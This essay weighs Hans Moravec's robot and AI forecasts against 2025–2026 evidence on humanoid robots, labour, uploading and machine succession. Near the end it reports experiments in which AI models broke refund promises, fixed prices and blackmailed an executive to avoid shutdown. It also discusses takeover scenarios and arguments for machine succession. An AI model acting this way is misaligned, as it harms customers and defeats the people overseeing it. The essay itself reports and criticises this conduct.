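The humanoid robots of 2025 and 2026 are the closest attempt at building the robots Moravec forecast. IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 shipped in 2025, over 85 percent of them for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. Of these, 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots in total.

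TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a smaller total for the same six months, about 19,100, but puts over 70 percent in industrial and commercial use. The two breakdowns are hard to reconcile unless "commercial" includes robots hired to dance or greet customers. The robotics federation counts only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres that do commercial or professional work, and finds about 7,000 sold in 2025. It says most applications are specialised and often need a remote human operator.

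How customers use these robots is better evidence than manufacturers' videos. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid what the robot can't do. Independent tests of home robots are scarce. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo, a humanoid that the company 1X was offering to households for $20,000. An employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot throughout her test, and Neo took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

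Newman thinks hands are a large part of the problem. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match the range of movement, and some fingertips carry thousands of sensors, but no company has made sensors that small survive heavy use. He also thinks no one has solved how a robot should pick an object out of clutter or change its plan when a bolt sticks. A robot that cleans bathrooms needs both of these skills, as well as dexterous hands with durable touch sensors.

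### 2020 and 2030: learning and rehearsal

Moravec proposed a simple way for the 2020 robot to learn. At each step, its program would offer several alternatives, such as chopping with the right or left hand, each weighted by how desirable it was. "Pain" programs would lower the weights of recent choices when they detected trouble, and "pleasure" programs would raise them when a task went well. A robot that kept hitting its right elbow would gradually switch to its left hand. Its owner could also train it by saying "good" or "bad."

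Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning, and it worked in software before his deadline. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human by playing millions of games against itself, with winning and losing as its only reward. Companies later trained language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which is close to Moravec's "good" and "bad." But a kitchen robot can't learn to hold a plate through millions of failed attempts, and household robots on sale in 2020 did not learn new chores this way.

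Moravec had seen that difficulty and proposed the 2030 robot as his answer. It would carry a simulation of itself and its surroundings and do its trial and error there, where mistakes would do no harm. By running the simulation slightly faster than real time, it could preview an action and stop if the result looked bad. It could also replay the day's work in its spare time and try variations. The robot would have to recognise almost everything it saw so that the simulation gave each object the right behaviour.

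In 2003 Moravec expected thousands of programmers and "experience-gathering robots" to build these simulators. Manufacturers are now developing something similar. According to Counterpoint, they are adding world models, neural networks that predict what will happen next, to the systems that turn camera images and instructions into movements. These networks learn from recorded experience, which helps explain why so many humanoids go to research and data production instead of to customers who would put them to work. The forecast for 2030 has three more years to run and may well come true in some form, but a robot that plans well will still need the hands that Moravec predicted for the 2010 robot.

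### Moravec's paradox

Moravec put reasoning last, in the 2030s, although he thought it was the easier part. He explained that reasoning programs could handle only small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared for them, and cameras produced too much data, with too much noise. Once a robot had a good simulation of its surroundings, a reasoning program could use that simulation, and the combination would have most human abilities. He expected the reasoning software to become "quite superhuman" in the meantime.

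Moravec did not foresee that software could learn about the world from text. In 1991 he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it contained no information about bicycles or people. Language models later learned about both from text, without a robot body. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof in November 2026, when no robot on sale could reliably clean a bathroom.

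This looks like a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that this is because animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people aren't very good at it.

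Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objected in January 2026 that nobody had ever tested Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he describes a test that would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the results. He thinks the paradox appears only because researchers leave out most of the tasks. Nobody discusses tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or tasks that neither can do, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they would suggest a paradox whatever the full sample showed.

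The objection is sound and applies to the comparison between the Riemann hypothesis and a bathroom, which is only one pair of tasks, chosen for their contrast. The events of 2026 fit the paradox but do not confirm it as a general rule.

Computer vision, Narayanan's best counterexample, is less damaging to Moravec than it seems. Vision was supposed to be one of the hard problems, yet it improved dramatically around 2012. Narayanan says this took until then because the method needed graphics chips. Moravec had said that computers were bad at perception because they were about a million times too slow, so he would have expected vision to improve with faster hardware. Robot hands are harder to reconcile with his explanation, because they still lag after enormous gains in computing power.

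Narayanan also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, which is hard to defend for mathematics after the Riemann proof. He may still be right about why some fields are harder for AI. He suggested that AI struggles with legal argument because nothing can check millions of attempts quickly and accurately. Mathematics has such a check, and Alpöge's proof came in a form that a computer could verify line by line.

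### Work, income and European unemployment

Moravec had thought about who would buy the goods if robots did the work. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* he describes an economy in which robots run farming and manufacturing while most people earn a living by providing services to one another. Those people buy food and goods from the automated companies, but the companies have few employees to spend money on services in return, so money accumulates with the owners. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

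He expected voters to stop this by taxing the companies and paying the money out as pensions. Governments would gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth" until almost everyone qualified. When Platt asked him the same question, he answered more briefly that a corporate tax would fund "lifetime social-security payments" for all. Laws built into the companies' software would keep them paying.

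The plan assumes that ordinary voters will still be able to outvote the owners once they have no work to withhold, and Moravec gives little reason to believe this beyond the voters' numbers. Retirement ages have so far tended to rise rather than fall. In 1983 the United States passed a law that gradually raised its age for a full pension from 65 to 67. There is more evidence for his account of where the money would go. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6 percent of US national income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

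Moravec thought the change had already started in Europe, where he believed unemployment was "up to around 15 percent" and would essentially never come down. His figure was too high. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, put the 1995 rate at between 10 and 11 percent for the fifteen countries then in the union, although Spain and Finland had rates of 15 percent or more.

The prediction was wrong too. Unemployment across the EU's present 27 members was about 7 percent in 2008, about 11 percent in 2013 and around 6 percent by early 2026, according to Eurostat. About three-quarters of people aged 20 to 64 had a job in 2024, a record, so unemployment had not fallen simply because people gave up looking for work.

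American figures from late 2026 show little sign of a general loss of work. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, according to HRD America, although payrolls shrank by 6,000. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, in a country with about 160 million jobs. Employment has fallen further in some occupations. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in October that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak.

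None of this settles Moravec's forecast for 2040, which was about ability. He said that robots would do every job better than people. People could still keep their jobs after that if they were cheaper than robots, if the law required a human, or if customers preferred one. Companies could also lay off many workers long before machines were better at everything.

Even in office work, where AI is strongest, its abilities are uneven. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves its models to users. For Moravec to be right, AI would have to close such gaps in every occupation by about 2040, and robots would have to master repairing cars and cleaning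 bathrooms, which he had expected them to do around 2010.

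## Succession, mind uploading and expansion into space

The last date in Moravec's forecast is 2040, when he expected robots to do every job better than people. He thought robot-run companies would then support everyone in comfort for a period. Platt compares the people of that period to slave owners whose servants never complain. Moravec expected developments in space to bring the period to an end.

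### From the asteroid belt to the end of humanity

In Moravec's scenario, people write laws into the software of robot-run companies, which compete within those laws. Competition leads the companies to look for cheap energy and raw materials. The asteroid belt has minerals, sunlight and no rules on pollution, noise or safety, and robots don't need air. A company would send a small "seed colony" to build whatever it needed from local ore, including copies of itself, and the finished factories would drop goods to Earth. This step follows well enough from the profit motive, but it assumes machines that can copy themselves from ore, which nobody has built.

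In Moravec's scenario, a company then goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised in space. "The result is self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife," he told Platt. He gives no reason why creditors, competitors or governments would leave such valuable machines alone.

In Moravec's scenario, the abandoned machines keep competing and multiplying until they have used up the local materials. His claim that this would happen quickly is reasonable if the machines can copy themselves. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 billion billion tonnes, and a one-tonne colony that doubled every year would reach that mass in about 61 years.

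Moravec expects intelligence to be the machines' most useful skill, so they would shrink to save material for better brains. They would rarely fight, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces." He then predicts that they would work on a subatomic scale, in a region of space that glows warmly and contains hardly anything a person could see. He doesn't explain how, saying only that they will "transform matter in some way."

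Moravec expects the machines to want the Earth eventually. He predicts a "swift and painless" takeover because they will be too advanced for people to understand what is happening. That is a reason to expect a swift takeover, but not a painless one. His argument against war is no reason to think people would be safe either, since it applies to rivals strong enough to inflict heavy losses in a fight.

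Finally, the machines re-create human civilisation in simulation. Moravec says they will be curious about humans for the same reason that humans are curious about the origins of life, and that preserving people this way will take few resources. But curiosity would not necessarily stop the machines from harming humans, since people who are curious about the origins of life still kill bacteria.

The re-creation also requires the machines to work out the past by tracing the movements of atoms backwards. The mathematician Roger Penrose (1990) had already called this idea "a total misconception" in *Matter Over Mind*, his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He argued that no increase in computing power could make it work, because nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough. Some of the information has also left the Earth as light, which no machine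 can overtake.

People have a more active part in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an earlier article adapted from *Mind Children*. They move their minds into computers and join a "supercivilization" that spreads outward from the sun, turning lifeless matter into mind. In the version Moravec told Platt, people stay on Earth and the machines return to claim it.

### The simulation argument

Platt noticed that if machines can simulate the whole of human history, the present might be one of their simulations. Moravec agreed at once. He said the machines would run our world many times, while the original happened at most once, so we are much more likely to be in a simulation.

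If the machines ran 999 simulations whose inhabitants had exactly the experiences that people had in the original world, nobody could tell from the inside which world they were in. If each of the thousand worlds were equally likely, the chance of being in the original would be one in a thousand. Moravec called the chance that things are as they seem "essentially negligible," but thought we might as well pretend that the world is real.

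The argument assumes that simulated people are conscious. If they aren't, anyone who is conscious can be sure of not being simulated. The argument also assumes that the machines will choose to run the simulations. Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) leaves that open and concludes that at least one of these is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none choose to run them, or we almost certainly live in one.

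Penrose's objection to reconstructing the past weakens Moravec's promise of resurrection more than it weakens the argument for doubting that our world is real. Machines that couldn't recover the real past would be unable to bring back the people who lived in it, but they could still simulate invented people, who would have the same reason to doubt their world.

### Whether the machines would keep human values

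Moravec told Platt that robots would learn everything they knew from people and that their goals would imitate ours. Platt adds that even superhuman machines should keep many human priorities, since they develop from our programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA.

Platt then asked why robot-run companies wouldn't look for loopholes in their instructions, as ordinary companies do. Moravec replied that law-abiding companies would suppress rogue ones, by force if necessary, and that antitrust rules would make very large companies split up. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first. Moravec conceded that the system was unstable, and called writing these laws "the most important thing humanity ever does."

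Moravec's police would be most useful if companies went wrong one at a time. If they all ran the same software, any flaw would be present in all of them, including those responsible for enforcement.

A deeper problem is that the scenario's happy ending needs competition to remove the machines' laws but leave their affection for humanity, or at least their interest in it. The laws are in the machines' software, so they should still be there after a bankruptcy. The abandoned machines can run wild only if competition then removes the laws, presumably because machines that ignore them grow faster. Moravec could answer that obeying the laws slows growth much more than curiosity does. But leaving the Earth to its inhabitants would slow growth too, and he doesn't expect the machines to do that.

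Recent experiments have put AI systems in situations close to the one Platt worried about. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported on a simulated vending-machine business run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The model promised a customer a refund and then deliberately didn't pay it, and in a version with competitors, it organised them to fix prices. Moravec's antitrust rules would have to prevent such price-fixing. However, the instructions practically encouraged ruthlessness, and no one had given the model a legal code to follow.

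Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) comes closer to a test of explicit rules. Its researchers gave sixteen models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't stop it. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often a deployed system would behave this way. The experiment does show that a plain-language rule doesn't bind these systems as a line of code would.

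Moravec himself has come to doubt the plan. He stopped giving talks and interviews a few years after his 1999 book *Robot*, but in April 2026 he agreed to see a journalist from New York magazine. The magazine published "Hans Moravec Was Right About AI. Is He Right About the Fate of Humanity?" in July. He was 77 and retired, and myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles, largely confined him to a reclining chair. He spent much of the day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power, starships and the progress of AI.

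Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the interview, reports that Moravec considered AI to be developing roughly as he had predicted and thought the rest wouldn't take long. Handley's Spanish article, *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026), gives a stronger version, in which progress is even faster than he expected.

Moravec admitted that he had made one large mistake in expecting programmers to build advanced AI from modules, each with its own abilities and prohibitions, so that people would decide every detail of a machine's motives. Modern systems are neural networks, which learn their abilities from data. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on them down the corridor from Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec hadn't taken them seriously. He thought they copied the outward form of the brain without anyone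 understanding it. ChatGPT's fluency astonished him. In *After Life* he had compared neural networks' learning to that of slugs, although he allowed that the approach could solve the whole problem given enough time.

Moravec now doubts that anyone can control these networks, because people grow them instead of writing them, and he pointed to the ways they already get around restrictions. This removes the basis for the built-in laws he described to Platt, but he still thinks that humans will have to make way for the machines.

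Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws the opposite conclusion from the same doubt. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he argued that powerful machines can be dangerous without hating people. If they don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." His host replied that today's chatbots mostly try to help. That is true, but nobody has yet seen how such a system behaves when people can't correct it, which is the situation created by the bankruptcy Moravec forecasts.

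### Descendants or extinction

Moravec objected when Platt said the machines would bring about humanity's demise. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents. He had used the comparison for years. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, quotes him as looking forward in 1987 to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants."

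Unlike the robots in Moravec's succession, human children don't usually need their parents' planet for themselves, and they continue the biological line when they outlive their parents. "No Loyalty to DNA" (Leithauser, *New Yorker*, 1989) described the machines as a new branch on the tree of life. A new branch can grow while the old one survives, so Moravec needs a separate argument for why humans should disappear.

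Moravec's practical argument is that an ice age, a disease, a comet or a change in the sun will eventually destroy a species that stays as it is. That is a good reason to spread beyond the Earth or to change the human body, but neither requires machines to take the Earth from the people still living on it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, explained the comparison in a German interview in *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Pörksen, 2000). Weizenbaum, the child of Jewish parents, had fled Nazi Germany in 1936. The Nazis had called Jews vermin, which made murdering them seem acceptable. Weizenbaum thought that describing people as information-processing machines, which a better machine could replace, would also destroy respect for human life. He did not accuse Moravec of sympathy with the Nazis.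 He thought machines of the kind Moravec described were many generations away, if they were possible at all, but he worried about the effect of the idea in the present.

Pörksen told Weizenbaum that he didn't find the comparison convincing and that people don't simply absorb the metaphors around them. Weizenbaum answered that the crowds of the Nazi period had done so, but he offered no evidence that Moravec's readers had come to value people less. He granted that a scientist can describe the brain as a machine without thinking it disposable, and said he objected to the claim that a person is *nothing but* a machine.

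His claim that Moravec despised the body is better supported. Lingua Franca, a magazine about academic life, quotes Moravec as resenting his bodily drives, which "take an enormous amount of effort to satisfy." Someone who sees the body as a nuisance will more easily accept a machine as a full continuation of a person.

According to Huxiu, Moravec recalled in the 2026 interview that he had debated Weizenbaum in Germany before an audience that favoured Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum said that Moravec was in effect proposing the genocide of biological humans. Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts forever, but this doesn't answer the charge, because the fact that everyone eventually dies doesn't justify killing anyone.

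Penrose's objection concerns what the machines would be like. He distinguished three views of the mind:

- A computer that runs the right program is conscious, whatever it is made of. Moravec takes this for granted.
- A computer could imitate everything the brain does without being conscious. The philosopher John Searle holds this view.
- The brain does something that no computation can imitate. This is Penrose's own view.

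If Searle is right, machines could surpass people in every ability and still feel nothing. Succession by such machines would leave the planet to what Penrose calls "insentient robots," and the new civilisation would be neither good nor bad for anyone. Comparing the machines to children assumes that they would be conscious.

In Platt's account, Moravec replies that if a robot seems conscious and claims to be, nobody can prove that it isn't. That may justify treating such a robot kindly, but it is a poor reason to replace every being known to be conscious with robots that might not be.

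Penrose based his view on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of rules for arithmetic, the theorem gives a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their understanding must go beyond rules. Critics usually answer that people can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and they can't be certain that their own reasoning is. *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995) reviewed Penrose's next book on the subject five months before the Wired profile appeared.

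Penrose expected computers never to achieve genuine insight, however fast they became. That view is hard to maintain, at least in mathematics, the field from which he drew his argument, now that Alpöge has found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct in November 2026. The proof doesn't affect Searle's view, because a machine could find it without feeling anything.

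### Uploading

Mind uploading would let people take part in the succession. Moravec's argument for it began in high school, when a classmate insisted that no machine could be truly human. Moravec asked him to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job. No single replacement seems to turn the person into something else, yet by the end the whole brain is artificial.

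*After Life* describes how the robot surgeon applies this idea layer by layer. The surgeon's hand scans the top few millimetres of the brain, recording their chemistry and the signals between neurons, and the surgeon writes a program that reproduces them. The patient then holds down a button that lets the program take over from that layer, and compares the program with the original tissue. If they feel the same, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the old body dies and the surgeon connects the program to a new body.

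Penrose found this "horrific" and suspected that the patient's awareness would fade without the patient noticing. The button can't rule this out, because the program sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as the tissue did, and the patient would report no difference whether or not awareness had faded. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that such a patient is implausible, because a rational person whose thinking was unimpaired would be badly mistaken about their own experience. His argument makes Penrose's outcome less plausible but doesn't exclude it.

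Even if the program is conscious, it might not be the same person as the patient. The argument that it is the same person rests on continuity, since the patient never loses consciousness or their train of thought. But Moravec also points out that the finished program can run on two machines at once. The two copies would soon have different memories and would be different people, so they can't both be the patient, and nothing favours one over the other. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether uploading that destroys the brain is survival or reproduction.

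In *Mind Children*, Moravec answered that a person is a pattern and survives wherever the pattern does. The philosopher Derek Parfit had reached a related position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what matters is that someone's memories and character continue, even if they continue in two people and neither is strictly the original. On Parfit's view, the patient can look forward to the operation without deciding which copy is the real one.

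Uploading might disappoint someone who chose it to live forever, because Moravec's uploaded people would not stay themselves for long. They would think a thousand times faster, reduce their capacity for boredom and exchange memories with others. Eventually, he writes, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences."

Brain research is still very far from making the uploading operation possible. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simple computer model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

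Researchers have mapped only tiny pieces of mammalian brains in comparable detail. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Harvard and Google published a map of a similar piece of human cortex in 2024, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres would take up about 2 million petabytes.

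More storage wouldn't be enough. These projects cut dead tissue into thin slices and image them with electron microscopes, which shows where neurons connect but only partly how strongly they affect each other. The MICrONS team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it was alive, which helps to link wiring to activity. Moravec's surgeon would have to map the wiring and record the activity at the same time, for every neuron in a conscious person's brain.

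Moravec no longer wants the operation. Huxiu reports that he thinks it sounds uncomfortable and a little painful, and that even in the 1990s he didn't expect to live to see it. That is hard to reconcile with *After Life*, which includes him among those looking forward to "a few eons of exploring the universe."

### Free choice and the rolling boulder

Moravec gave Platt two accounts of how much say people would have. When Platt asked whether his work was manipulative, he said people like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder" and that progress, like evolution, is "inflicted on people." A few minutes later he said he was only suggesting "that we give people a choice." They could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and later whether to upgrade to one that learned, and then to one that claimed to be conscious.

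Both statements can be true, because each customer may choose freely while nobody chooses the overall result, as when millions of people bought cars and cities filled with traffic. But then buying robots in a free market isn't consent to the succession. Someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom hasn't agreed to hand over the Earth, and the machines from space would also displace people who never bought one. Later choices would also be less free, because robots would be advising customers on decisions about robots. Moravec predicts that a fourth-generation robot will explain, "because it loves you," why something its owner wants to do is a mistake.

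The boulder comparison does not fit technology in general. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. But human cloning offered little money and no military advantage, while AI offers a great deal of both.

Wright finds the same belief in inevitability behind the argument that America must build superintelligence before China does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading AI companies to slow down, while warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call, but President Trump dismissed it as a "SICK conspiracy" that would help China. Their dispute is about whether rivals would slow down too, and governments can negotiate over that in a way they couldn't over natural selection.

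### Who defends succession now

Moravec has influenced both sides of the present debate. Huxiu reports that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson used early internet mailing lists to discuss the questions he raised, and that his graphs strongly influenced the futurist Ray Kurzweil. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) traces to Moravec and Kurzweil the hope that technology will free the mind from the body.

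Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is now the most prominent scientist to defend succession openly. Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* quotes him as saying in 2023 that "we should not resist succession." In September 2025 Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons to think it inevitable: no single authority decides for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to gain power over time. Even if all four are correct, they show only that succession is likely, and someone who accepts them could still want to delay it. Lovely also reports that Google co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "speciesist."

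Wright presents succession as a common belief among Silicon Valley's leaders, but some of the examples don't fit. The investor Peter Thiel hesitated in a 2025 interview when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether the human race should survive, but then said yes. The investor Marc Andreessen attacks the idea of existential risk in his 2023 manifesto, yet he wants humans to be the masters of technology. Musk wants people to merge with machines and settle other planets. All three favour building powerful AI, which may lead to succession even if they don't want it, but none argues that humanity should let machines replace it.

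Among the opponents, Soares expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone and denies that machines that don't care about people would be worthy heirs. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to any rule by machines. "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human," he said in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).
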